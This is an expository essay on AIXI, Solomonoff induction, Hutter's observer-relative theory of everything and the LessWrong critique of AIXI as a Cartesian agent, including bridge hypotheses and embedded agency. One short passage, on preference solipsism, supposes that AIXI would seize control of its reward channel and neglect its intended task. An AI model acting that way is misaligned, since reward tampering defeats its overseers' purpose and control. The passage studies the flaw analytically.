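Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then a program could also run this environment, so the environment would have a prior weight w above zero. Let a reward of 1 in every future cycle have a value of 1. AIXI would receive no reward, so its expected future reward would fall towards zero and eventually drop below w. But the frustrating environment assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its probability is still at least w, and in that environment any other action would be worth 1. Deviating is therefore worth at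 least w, which is more than AIXI expects from the action it takes. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so no program can compute AIXI's actions.

The hypothesis class contains only environments that programs can compute or approximate from below, and AIXI meets neither condition. It takes one definite action from a finite list, so a program that could eventually confirm the right action would have computed it. Wyeth and Hutter place AIXI at a higher level of incomputability than the environments it considers. According to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

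How much this matters depends on what is in the environment. Leike and Hutter say that agents like AIXI typically function well only if the true environment is in their class of environments, and they consider this a rather weak assumption because the class is so large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the assumption more warily, as one of the things that make AIXI's success possible.

AIXI's class of environments can include the room around it, because the room's program receives AIXI's actions as inputs. A room that also holds a second AIXI is not in the class, because the first would perceive the second's actions, and no program in the class can produce them. Leike and colleagues later built a class that does contain its own optimal agents, by letting each program query an oracle that gives partly random answers about the other programs.

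Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, though Hutter had earlier thought it was. If it were, a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though one would never know when it had settled. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish. Another is that the usual definition of value for an infinite lifetime counts rewards only in futures that never end. The guesses do settle if value is defined differently and the agent only has to come within a small margin of the best value.

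### AIXItl

Hutter defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle, by limiting the length l of the programs and the time t they may take in each cycle. Each program is a policy that outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward under ξ. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the policies that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining policies within the limits and takes the action with the highest estimate.

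AIXItl takes time on the order of t · 2^l per cycle, plus a very long initial search for proofs, so it is computable but far too slow to use. Measured by provable value estimates, it does at least as well as any policy within its time and length limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. It disregards good policies that lack such a proof. AIXItl keeps AIXI's standard of value, expected reward under ξ, but every program it runs is a candidate policy, so it never has to run a model of the world.

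## Hutter's argument that a complete theory must locate the observer, 1997 to 2010

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI both apply a universal distribution to a reasoner's inputs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead applied one to the complete history of a universe, represented as a string. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on a Big Computer. In a computable universe, time passes in discrete steps, and a finite number of bits describes the universe's state at each step.

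A single computer can run all the computable universes by alternating between their programs. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on through an infinite list. Each program gets infinitely many steps, so the computer eventually simulates every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants wouldn't notice the pauses, because time in their universe advances only when its program runs.

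The program that computes every universe is very short, whereas a program for one particular universe is usually long. If the laws of a universe leave some events to chance, for example, its program has to list how each of them turned out. The program for all universes needs no such list, because it runs every outcome. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes a shorter program than computing just one, as with the program that prints every possible book.

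Observers play a small part in this picture. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a longer paper from 2000, Schmidhuber sets h(y) = 1 if the universe y contains a particular observer, such as yourself, and h(y) = 0 otherwise. Among the universes that contain you, the probability that you are in universe x is then proportional to its prior probability P(x), which is higher for universes with short programs. You can use this to work out which universe you are probably in, but not where you are in it, and you can't predict what you will see next without knowing your location.

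### Larger worlds and weaker predictions

Hutter (2010) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that this omission can make a theory worthless. He uses "theory of everything" to mean a program that generates the whole universe. He starts with a series of models of increasingly large worlds.

A young child sees itself as the centre of the world. The geocentric model moves the centre to the middle of the Earth, and the child can now ask why it is this person and not another. The heliocentric model makes the Earth the third of eight planets, and modern cosmology makes the Sun one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. The larger models predict more, but they don't explain why we are in this place rather than another.

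For these models, the gain clearly outweighed the loss, but Hutter thinks this eventually reverses as the worlds grow. The physicist Lee Smolin, for example, proposed that every black hole produces new universes with different properties. This would explain why a universe like ours exists, but you can't use it to predict the properties that vary until you say which universe is ours.

Hutter's extreme case is what he calls the All-a-Carte model. Write the natural numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and join them into one string:

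11011100101…

Every finite string occurs somewhere in the All-a-Carte string. A file could encode the history of our universe, like a very detailed three-dimensional film from the big bang to the end. If the universe is finite, so is the file, and the string contains it. A tiny program therefore generates a perfect description of everything that ever happens. But the program predicts nothing, because the string also contains every other continuation of our past.

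You could make predictions if you knew your position in the string. For example, someone at the centre of the stretch 001011011 will find 0010 on the left and 1011 on the right. But the string lists the numbers in order, so the address of our universe's file is the file itself, read as a number. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing because stating the address takes about as many bits as stating the entire history.

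Schmidhuber's multiverse has the same defect in a milder form. To find our universe in it, you need the program that generates our universe, which physicists were already looking for.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

Hutter's repair is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. A complete theory then consists of two programs. The universe program q generates a world u, and the observer program s reads u and extracts one observer's percepts o:

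U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about human perception. The program s has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. If the universe is computable, observation inside it is computable too, so such a program exists.

The data are the observer's percepts up to now. For a person, they would include everything experienced since birth, including the results of experiments and the contents of books. Hutter's selection rule considers only pairs whose output matches these data in every bit, and chooses the pair with the smallest total length:

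minimize Length(q) + Length(s), where U(s, U(q)) begins with the percepts so far

You forecast the next percepts by continuing to run the selected pair. The All-a-Carte model now ranks last instead of first because, although its q is tiny, its s contains the gigantic address.

The rule compares only o with the data. Its only condition on u is that a short s can extract the right percepts from it.

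In *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, Hutter (2011) calls the observer's location necessary and sufficient for avoiding theories of nothing. It is sufficient only if the length of s is counted too. The All-a-Carte model would give perfect forecasts if it included the observer's address, but anyone able to write down that address would already know the future.

### The cost of an address

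Hutter estimates both lengths for our own universe. For q, he treats the standard model of particle physics and gravity as if they were together a complete theory. The equations and their twenty or so measured constants fill about a page, the meanings of the symbols another, and the underlying mathematics a third. A working simulation would take perhaps ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectures that the shortest program is much shorter, maybe a tenth of that. String theory comes out at about the same length, because it needs fewer constants but must specify how its extra dimensions are curled up.

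To locate the observer, Hutter sorts the stars by the date they formed. There are about 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, and he multiplies by three to allow for earlier generations of stars. Picking one out of 3 × 10²² takes log₂(3 × 10²²), or about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33.

The total is 111 bits, less than a thousandth of the estimate for physics, and it would still be less than a hundredth if the shortest program for physics were a tenth as long as estimated. The number of bits grows logarithmically, so a universe with twice as many stars adds only one bit. Hutter concludes that theories in which we occupy a random place in a huge universe are justified, because they predict so much more and need so few extra bits.

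The 111 bits cover only the address, given existing lists of stars, planets and people. But u is a string of bits without labels, so the program s also needs instructions for recognising a star or a person in that string and working out what reaches the person's senses. Hutter includes perceptual ability in his formal definition of s, but leaves it out of this estimate and gives no figure for it.

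The part of the program that locates the observer could easily be longer than the part that generates the universe. *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger 2021) divides the shortest program for a person's conscious experience into four parts. The first generates the universe, and the second finds the person's mind in it, an idea Leuenberger takes from Hutter. The third uses the physical events in the mind to work out which computations it performs, and the fourth derives the experience from those computations. Leuenberger expects the third part to take many more bits for a brain simulated on an ordinary computer than for a biological brain, because it has to find the simulated neurons beneath layers of software.

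This doesn't undermine Hutter's case for large universes, because a small universe with the same people in it would need much the same instructions, s, for reading their senses. It matters more when the rival program predicts the percepts without generating a universe. That program has no observer to locate, so the whole length of s counts against the physical theory.

### All universes for a constant

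Schmidhuber's multiverse does surprisingly well under the selection rule. Put the output of each program in its own row of an endless table, and read the table along its diagonals to get a single string. Call the program that prints this string q̌. Given an ordinary theory (q, s), Hutter builds an observer program for the multiverse by joining three pieces: instructions r for picking a row out of the string, the program q to say which row, and s to find the observer in that row. The total length is

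Length(q̌) + Length(r) + Length(q) + Length(s)

The first two terms do not depend on q or s, so the theory that all computable universes exist is longer than the best ordinary theory by at most a constant, however much data you have.

The ordinary theory is preferred, but observation can't strengthen that preference, because both theories predict the same percepts forever, as the alternator and the pendulum do. Hutter says there is no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse. In his scheme, at least, the difference between one universe and all of them is a few connecting instructions.

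### Partial theories and chance

No existing theory reproduces every bit of anyone's percepts. Hutter therefore adds a table of corrections to a theory that is incomplete or slightly wrong, and includes the table's length in the total. In his example, the data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky more or less as we see it, so its observer program s is simple. The heliocentric model has a simpler q, but its s must convert positions relative to the Sun into positions seen from the Earth.

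If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if

Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G)

where G and H stand for geocentric and heliocentric. To take invented numbers, if the simpler orbits save 2,000 bits and the conversion costs 500, the heliocentric model wins by 1,500 bits. Any errors in the geocentric predictions add to its table of corrections and widen the gap.

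This example is good evidence for the view that a predictor of percepts can end up with a theory of the world. The data are only positions in the sky, and even if the two models agree about all of them, the rule still favors the one in which the Earth moves.

For theories that involve chance, Hutter replaces the two programs with probability distributions. Q(u) is the probability of a universe, and S(o | u) is the probability of the percepts o in that universe. The probability of the percepts under the whole theory is

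P(o) = Σ S(o | u) · Q(u)

and the rule now minimizes

Length(Q) + Length(S) − log₂ P(o)

The last term is the log loss from Solomonoff's theory, and it works like the table of corrections. It is the number of bits needed to record whatever the theory left to chance. For example, suppose the observer sees everything and the data is the string 110010010000111111…, which is π in binary. If you treat the bits as coin tosses, Q is very simple, but the last term grows by one bit per toss. A program for π is somewhat longer, but its last term is zero. If it is 100 bits longer, its total is smaller once there are more than 100 bits of data.

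The last term is large for quantum theories because they leave so much to chance. Schmidhuber suspects that a short program generates the apparent randomness, as one can for the digits of π. His 2000 paper recommended looking for hidden patterns in the decay of neutrons. Finding such a program would make the complete theory much shorter.

### From a random universe back to M

Hutter offers a proof that the selection rule's bias toward short programs leads to correct predictions. The proof relies on what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption, that all computable universes exist and we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program. To make "equally likely" precise, he considers only programs of up to L bits and then lets L grow without limit.

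We are more likely to be in the universe of a short program, even though this assumption, if anything, favours long ones. Most programs of up to L bits have close to L bits, but adding unread bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does, so a shorter program has more full-length copies. With 20 bits available, a 10-bit program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies and a 13-bit program has 2⁷ = 128. We are therefore eight times as likely to be in the universe of the shorter one, the same ratio as if each extra bit had halved a program's weight.

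Let l be the length of the shortest program that prints the history so far, and l′ the length of the shortest one that prints this history followed by a particular future. About 2^(L−l) programs agree with the past, and about 2^(L−l′) of these lead to that future. Its probability is therefore roughly

2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^−(l′−l)

The limit L cancels out. As L grows, the distribution over histories becomes Solomonoff's M.

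Hutter's proof, unlike M alone, gives a reason to treat program length as a guide to what exists, because the weight of a hypothesis is the share of real universes in which it is true. But this reason depends on assuming that all these universes are real, which no observation could refute if our own universe is computable. In a discussion titled *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe*, fryolysis (2023) doubted that computability is as weak an assumption as Hutter makes it sound. Leuenberger replied there in 2025 that it might be better to assume only that science is limited to computable models, and nothing about the universe. That would be safer, but the claim would then be about our models rather than the world.

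To simplify the proof, Hutter sets s to the identity, the program that copies its input, so the observer sees the entire universe and has no location to specify. M in the proof is therefore a distribution over the histories of universes, which is how Schmidhuber used it, and not over anyone's percepts.

Putting s back gives the same distribution over percepts as M, up to a constant factor. If we choose both the universe q and the observer s at random, the pair acts as one random program that prints o. Sometimes s will be the copying program, and these cases alone give every percept string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under M. Conversely, M dominates every semicomputable semimeasure, including this one. Hutter can therefore describe M in terms of worlds with observers in them, but, as with the pendulum, we can't recover them from the probabilities.

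### An objective world and the bit string

Hutter makes two statements about reality that are hard to reconcile. In explaining his theory of knowledge, he writes that a bit string is the only observation, and that every richer ontology is constructed from it and is pure "imagination". Yet the second assumption he lists at the end is that an objective world exists independently of any particular observer in it.

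One can reconcile them by taking the first as a statement about evidence and the second as one about what exists. An astronomer may hold that the only data are marks on a screen and still believe in quasars. But the selection rule works in exactly the same way without the second assumption. You would write the same programs, compare the same lengths and make the same forecasts. The assumption only entitles you to call u the world, instead of an intermediate step in a calculation. (*Law without law* (2017) later tried to derive the appearance of an objective world from such a starting point, without assuming one.)

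A more technical difficulty is that the total length doesn't determine what belongs in q and what belongs in s. Let q₀ be a program for our universe and s₀ a program that extracts your percepts from it, with a total length of n bits. All the pairs in this table print the same percepts:

| What q generates | What s does | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | Finds you and extracts your percepts | n |
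| Your percepts, by running q₀ and s₀ internally | Copies them | n + a |
| An endless row of zeros | Ignores the zeros and runs q₀ and s₀ internally | n + b |
| All computable universes | Finds our universe, then you | n + c |

The constants a, b and c are the lengths of connecting instructions, and they don't grow with the data. The full descriptions are nearly equal in length, even though the worlds they describe range from an empty one to one containing everything computable.

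A defender could say that the rule asks for the shortest pair, and that the first row is shorter by a few bits. But this advantage exists only because Hutter's definition connects q to s free of charge, and it may not last. In the other three rows, q₀ and s₀ are parts of a single program, so they can share code. They probably have a good deal to share, since recognising a camera in a cloud of particles takes some of the same physics as moving the particles. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, gives the general relation:

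K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x*)

Here K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program for y given a shortest program for x. Describing two things together therefore saves the information they share. If the saving is larger than a, Hutter's rule ranks a world consisting only of your percepts above the universe in the first row.

Statisticians have a similar problem when they separate the pattern in some data from the noise. In the 1970s, as Bédard describes it, Kolmogorov specified a string x in two parts. The first part describes a set of strings that includes x, and the second gives the position of x in that set. For example, x might be 500 random bits with each bit written twice. One description uses the set of all 1,000-bit strings made of doubled bits, which takes very few bits to specify, and then needs 500 bits for the position. Another uses the set containing only x, which takes about 500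 bits to specify, and then needs none for the position. The totals are about the same, but only the first description separates the pattern from the noise.

So minimizing the total isn't enough. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls for a mathematical condition that forces a sensible division. Kolmogorov's condition was to take the simplest set whose total is close to the minimum. Here, that is the set of strings with doubled bits. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) also chooses the simplest model, and has to assume there is only one.

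Kolmogorov's condition doesn't solve Hutter's problem. In the statistical case, the second part only gives a position in a list, so it can't contain the description that belongs in the first part, whereas Hutter's s can be any program. Choosing the simplest q gives the endless row of zeros and puts all of physics inside s, while choosing the simplest s gives the copying program and a q that prints your percepts. Limiting s to giving an address and reading off what is there would exclude the row of zeros, but the simplest q might then be the program for all computable universes. We would need a further principle to define what a world is, and Hutter's paper doesn't provide one.

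### Whether a non-trivial q would be evidence

Hutter cautiously suggests that one might try to argue that a non-trivial q in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. The idea has some appeal. A program for physics generates distant stars and the insides of rocks, and the observer perceives almost none of this. If the shortest way to print one person's percepts still includes generating all of it, that is a remarkable fact about the percepts, and the obvious explanation is that an external world exists.

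As stated, though, the argument depends on the division between q and s. The row of zeros is a trivial q, but its s runs the same physics as before. A better question is whether the shortest program computes a universe at any point in producing the percepts, because the answer doesn't depend on where q ends and s begins.

The answer may depend on how much the observer has seen. Leuenberger notes that if an experience contains less information than a program for the universe and its observer, the shortest program for that experience won't have those components, and gives the example of a small animal with very few neurons. Similarly, a weather station that records one bit a day for a century produces about 36,500 bits, and a program that lists them is shorter than one that contains 160,000 bits of physics. The station is still in our universe, so a trivial q is not evidence that the universe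 is absent. Humans have far more data, so the argument might work for us.

Even then, inferring that a universe exists because the shortest program computes it requires the same assumption as believing in the pendulum, that program length is a guide to what exists. Universal self-sampling would justify this assumption, but it presupposes that all computable universes are real, so using it here would be circular. Without some other justification, a non-trivial q shows only that simulating a universe is an efficient way to compress the data.

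### In what sense the theory is subjective

Hutter calls a complete theory subjective because it includes s, which specifies whose percepts it predicts. He isn't referring to the special role that some interpretations of quantum mechanics give to observers, since the same point would hold if the camera were filming billiard balls. He also doesn't mean that the choice of theory is a matter of taste, since two people with the same data and the same universal machine would compute the same lengths. To predict your neighbour's percepts, you would keep q and replace s, so Hutter describes q as objective knowledge and s as subjective knowledge, although this distinction is only as clear as the one between the two programs.

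Needing to locate the observer is not a sign of phenomenalism, because physicists who began with an objective universe also had to do it. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) note that if the universe is large enough, all the data we have probably occur in many other places. A theory of the whole universe then can't predict what we will see next, because different copies of us may see different things. According to *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), the theory has no notion of "us". Srednicki and Hartle add a probability distribution over the copies, called the xerographic distribution. *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) concludes that the theory and this distribution can be tested only together, much as Hutter tests q and s together.

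Unlike Hutter, Srednicki and Hartle take our data as given and ask where in the universe they occur. If the data occur only once, their theory makes predictions without any extra distribution. Hutter's theory needs s even in that case, because it has to produce the data as well as locate them. An s that searched the universe for a match to the observer's past percepts would have to contain those percepts, and the selection rule would count every bit of them against the theory. Srednicki and Hartle use the data to help locate us in the universe their theory is about, whereas Hutter includes a universe in his theory because it shortens the description of the data.

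## The charge that the percept stream is treated as the universe, 2013 to 2014

Hutter's observer program s connects a world to someone's percepts, and a theorist can replace s with a better one. AIXI's definition has no separate place for such a program. In late 2013 Rob Bensinger began a series of essays on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI, whose main objection to both AIXI and Solomonoff induction was this gap. The ideas were largely Yudkowsky's. According to a note on the opening essay, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Yudkowsky set them out on Facebook and answered questions for several hours, and Bensinger then worked out how to present them. Bensinger continued the series in early 2014 with *Bridge Collapse*, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* and *The problem with AIXI*. The last is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a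 fictional defender of AIXI.

### Two explanations of the same colours

The opening essay introduces an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at a time. Each patch is cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M), and Cai's views so far are:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed laws. It assumes the four patches show, in order, the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two of its hypotheses fit all the views.

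| | How tiles look to Cai | How tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white |
| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

In the third view, the northern patch changes from yellow to cyan. Under A, the northern tile has turned from white to black. Under B, no tile ever turns black, so the northern tile must be grey and only looks black. The two hypotheses predict different colours later, so further views could distinguish them.

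The middle column contains the bridge hypotheses. B has simpler laws than A but needs a more complicated bridge. Bensinger warns against two extremes. If complicated bridges aren't penalized, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If only trivial bridges are allowed, the world ends up made of objects shaped exactly like the agent's mental states. Hutter's q and s can go wrong in the same two ways, giving a world that is an endless row of zeros or one that consists of your percepts.

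Bridges can also link an agent's experiences to its own hardware. Suppose an AI puts its transistors under a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. It still has to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its data. The answer is only one bit of information, but a complete description of the voltages doesn't include it.

### The fixed link

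A designer could avoid bridge hypotheses by building in a bridge axiom, a link that the agent can neither doubt nor adjust. Bensinger's central claim is that Solomonoff induction and AIXI have exactly this:

the reasoner senses n at time t + 1 ↔ the program prints n at time t

In the terms used for M, a program assigns probability 1 to the percepts x if its output begins with x, and 0 otherwise. Evidence can't change this rule, because the reasoner uses the rule to interpret all its evidence. In Bensinger's example, a program prints a "4", and AIXI can't evaluate the hypothesis that the 4 it senses is really the pattern 000110100110 somewhere inside that program. AIXI can switch to another program, but the rule linking programs to percepts stays the same.

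He concludes that such a reasoner "treats its perceptual stream as its universe". The external world matters to it only as a latent variable, something unobserved that it infers to help predict what it observes.

For perception, though, the axiom is less restrictive than it sounds. Both of Cai's hypotheses can be Solomonoff programs that simulate the grid, translate the four neighbouring tiles into colours and print them. The translation is then part of the program, so Bayes' rule tests it together with the laws. For example, if A needed 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, and B needed 15 and 20, B would start out 2¹⁵ times as probable, though later views could overturn that. Only the step from the printed symbol to the sensed symbol is fixed. Bensinger agrees that Cai's grid could be on a program's work tape, but objects that if Cai's hypotheses covered only the patterns that reach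 its senses, Cai would still be Cartesian.

No program can include a link to what the reasoner does with a percept once it has arrived. A program may simulate in full detail the computer that stores the reasoner's weights, but the actual weights follow Bayes' rule regardless of what happens to the simulated computer. In Bensinger's example of a pill that erases memories, a Solomonoff program can predict unusual percepts after the pill, but it can't represent the possibility that the reasoner will then be working from different memories. So the axiom impairs the reasoner's beliefs about itself the most.

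### Which program and which world

Bensinger also describes the problem as a difference between two questions. AIXI in effect tries to work out what sort of universe would be specially arranged to send it these data. He wants a reasoner to work out what sort of lawful universe would contain something like itself, with these data, in the ordinary course of events.

A security camera films part of a warehouse. The shortest program that prints the footage includes a model of the warehouse only if that makes the program shorter. If you start from lawful worlds instead, you ask which of them are likely to contain a camera with this footage. You then have a probability for each kind of warehouse, including what is in the rooms that the camera never films.

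Asking only which worlds contain such a reasoner would be a mistake, because Hutter's All-a-Carte string contains every possible reasoner. Bensinger asks for worlds in which the data are *likely* to arise, and he wants the bridges to be simple too, which would penalise the enormous address. His proposal has no equation, but a natural way to write it is

P(x) = Σ P(w) · P(b) · P(x | w, b)

where the sum runs over worlds w and bridges b. This closely resembles Hutter's complete theory, with the bridge in place of the observer program.

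The resemblance limits how much Bensinger's alternative could improve predictions. If a program can approximate P from below, M dominates P, so M's total log loss on the percepts exceeds the alternative's by at most a fixed number of bits. Xia makes a similar point in the dialogue, arguing that if naturalised reasoners predict sensory data better, AIXI will eventually promote a program that reasons as they do.

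Rob answers that a program can gain weight only by predicting past percepts better than its rivals. For every program that predicts the effects of self-modification correctly, he says, there are simpler ones that match its record so far and then go wrong. He is right that dominance offers little reassurance here, because it limits the total loss but not the harm from a single mistake, and an agent may get only one chance to alter its memory safely. His claim that the rivals are simpler is much weaker. A program that follows physics up to some event and then departs from it needs an instruction to do so, which would normally make it longer.

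### Three symptoms

Bensinger's three symptoms of Cartesianism, introduced earlier, are immortalism (AIXI can't foresee its own death), preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement. He argues that AIXI lacks self-improvement because it doesn't identify itself with its hardware. It may discover that a camera and a computer stand between it and the rest of the world, but it won't see how a better computer would improve its own reasoning. Programmers could reward it for upgrades, but he says it would then learn only which actions get people to press the reward button, not why upgrades are useful.

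Preference solipsism, or caring only about one's own inputs, would lead AIXI to seize control of its reward channel instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. This follows from the reward rather than the prior, because AIXI's equation multiplies a sum of rewards, r_k + … + r_m, by the universal mixture ξ, and you can replace the sum without changing ξ. Alex Mennen, who helped review the essays, proposed a variant of AIXI with preferences about patterns inside the environment program. For example, the variant might count the paperclips on the program's work tape. It has the same prior as AIXI, but its goal is about the hypothesised world.

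Such an agent would also act in a less phenomenalist way than AIXI. AIXI needs only the combined weight of all the programs that would return a given series of percepts, but an agent that counts paperclips needs each program's weight, since two programs with the same output may contain different numbers of paperclips. Its choices could therefore depend on how the weight is divided between programs like the pendulum and the alternator, even though no percept will ever distinguish them.

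### Simple worlds and simple bridges

In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger defines the goal as a method of prediction that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. The proposed prior favours simple universes and simple bridge hypotheses, and both can be revised in light of evidence.

Bensinger warns against trying to avoid the bridges by describing percepts and the world in a single vocabulary. His example is TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976 that treated gravity as a character that moves things. In one story, an ant slipped into a river and a friendly bird rescued it, but gravity had gone into the river too and had no friends, so "Gravity drowned." A reasoner that doesn't distinguish between types of things can make equally strange mistakes about its percepts, such as looking for the angular momentum of a string of bits.

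*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (January 2014) nevertheless calls bridges "extremely awkward". A designer might penalise complexity too heavily in bridges and too lightly in physics, or the reverse. Rules that work for one kind of brain might fail when that brain expands onto new hardware. The essay keeps bridges because learning needs both percepts and something to revise in light of them. Without a link between the two, Cai would record its colours but learn nothing from them.

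None of this amounted to a working theory. Xia points out that Rob hasn't shown mathematically that simple worlds plus simple bridges would give better results, and that the proposal's informality may hide flaws. Rob accepts this as a completely reasonable worry, but says it doesn't make AIXI any less flawed. He expects a better method to exist because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. One reader replied that exactly that kind of mistake would have maimed or killed their children if their parents hadn't been watching.

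### Glasses, retinas and algorithms

Another reader asked what in a bridge hypothesis identifies one of its ends as the self. Suppose that AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera, at a distance where everything appears upside down. AIXI checks that gravity still pulls the same way and that the lights are still fifteen feet above it, and concludes that the glass flips the image. This hypothesis about how the glass relates its percepts to the world looks very much like a bridge hypothesis. It is then unclear what distinguishes reading glasses from retinas. If there are n filters between the world and the percept, nothing seems to determine how many belong to the agent.

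The objection works well against bridges for perception, because Solomonoff programs can already contain as many filters as they need. But *Building Phenomenological Bridges* suggests where the self begins. Light reaches the retina, neurons fire, the visual cortex reconstructs an image, and that internal image changes the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in. Damage to memory changes this last stage itself, while a broken lens changes only its input. A bridge hypothesis could locate the self by identifying the physical process that updates the beliefs. Bensinger does this in *Bridge Collapse*, where Cai is a block of nine tiles in a larger grid and finer patterns in those tiles carry out its reasoning. Cai links its perceptions to its middle-left tile, and it can learn that other parts of the block correspond to its hypotheses and desires. It can then predict that an anvil landing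 on those tiles would end its perceptions.

The other reply came from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible series of percepts, and doesn't revise its beliefs as data arrive. It chooses the policy by considering what would happen in each possible world if its algorithm produced that policy. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* credits Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Dai with suggesting the theory as a way to avoid bridges.

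The argument starts from the fact that mathematical facts have physical consequences. Given Fermat's Last Theorem, you can predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, about what a certain algorithm outputs on a certain input. So the agent can ask what would follow from each possible output in the worlds it cares about. To do this, it has to judge which physical systems run the algorithm, which is the same difficulty as judging whether a particular computer really is searching for counterexamples. Any intelligent agent needs a way to make such judgments, so agents and their experiences need no special bridge.

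One response was that percepts keep a privileged role, because the theory's own equation still maximises over maps from sensory sequences to actions. That is true, but the theory uses percepts as inputs to a policy and assigns probabilities to worlds. The stronger doubt is that the theory may only generalise the bridge rather than remove it, since someone still has to say when a physical system runs an algorithm. Bensinger wrote that he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge how it bore on the problem. Kosoy and Appel later made the question of what counts as running an algorithm central to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where an operation called the "bridge transform" determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs.

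### Phenomenalism, a boundary, or both

Bensinger uses "Cartesian" for two different faults, the fixed link and the separation between agent and environment, and he offers different evidence for each.

The fixed link follows directly from the definitions of M and ξ, and it is phenomenalist in the sense used here. But calling the percept stream the reasoner's universe also suggests that its hypotheses contain no world, which the essays don't establish. According to the essays, a Solomonoff reasoner can form hypotheses about the source of its data, but not a range of hypotheses about how its own computations fit into that source.

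The case against AIXI is strong on the boundary between agent and environment. *Bridge Collapse* describes the two as machines, Alice and Everett, that affect each other only by exchanging bits. A volcano can physically destroy a robot, and a more realistic Everett could likewise rewrite Alice's tape or crush her, but AIXI's definition rules this out.

The case against Solomonoff's predictor is weaker because most of the examples involve actions, rewards or upgrades, which the predictor lacks. It has no hypothesis under which its own updating could fail, but that omission is not a belief that its updating is safe from physical damage.

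Fixing one fault doesn't necessarily fix the other. Cai would no longer be phenomenalist if it assigned probabilities to every arrangement of tiles and could revise its bridges from those arrangements to the colours it sees, but it could still keep the boundary by treating its own reasoning as something no tile could disturb. Conversely, joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter's variant that also predicts its own actions, lets one program explain both actions and percepts, but the link between the symbols the program prints and those the agent senses is as fixed as before.

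### Later versions of the charge

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object mainly to AIXI's boundary between agent and environment. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. They call agents like Alexei, including AIXI, "dualistic". An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. None of these conditions concerns what an agent's probabilities range over.

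Demski and Garrabrant agree with Bensinger that AIXI models the environment as if it had a slot for the agent, but they doubt his proposed remedy. They don't imagine that babies learn by forming separate hypotheses about the universe and joining them to self-knowledge with a bridge. Each such hypothesis also describes the world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere. This is perhaps an odd way for an agent inside the world to describe it.

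Their discussion of prediction suggests how the charge of phenomenalism could matter in practice. A Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses do not include the true environment can still keep its predictive loss within a fixed bound of its best hypothesis's loss, but its estimates of latent variables may be bad. On Bensinger's account, the whole external world is a latent variable for AIXI. In a world that no program can compute, AIXI might therefore predict its percepts about as well as any program could and still have poor beliefs about what causes them.

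In his version of the charge, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects instead to the idea of an intelligent program considered apart from the machine that runs it. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment in which it succeeds or fails. Changing f₂ can turn good behaviour into bad without any change to the software, so a claim about f₁ alone means little. He relies on Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI is guaranteed the top score on a standard measure of intelligence only if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) says that AI researchers have replaced Descartes's pineal gland, which was supposed to mediate between mind and body, with a Turing machine.

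Bennett instead describes mind, body and environment as a single system. He also replaces simplicity with "weakness", preferring the policy that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest policy.

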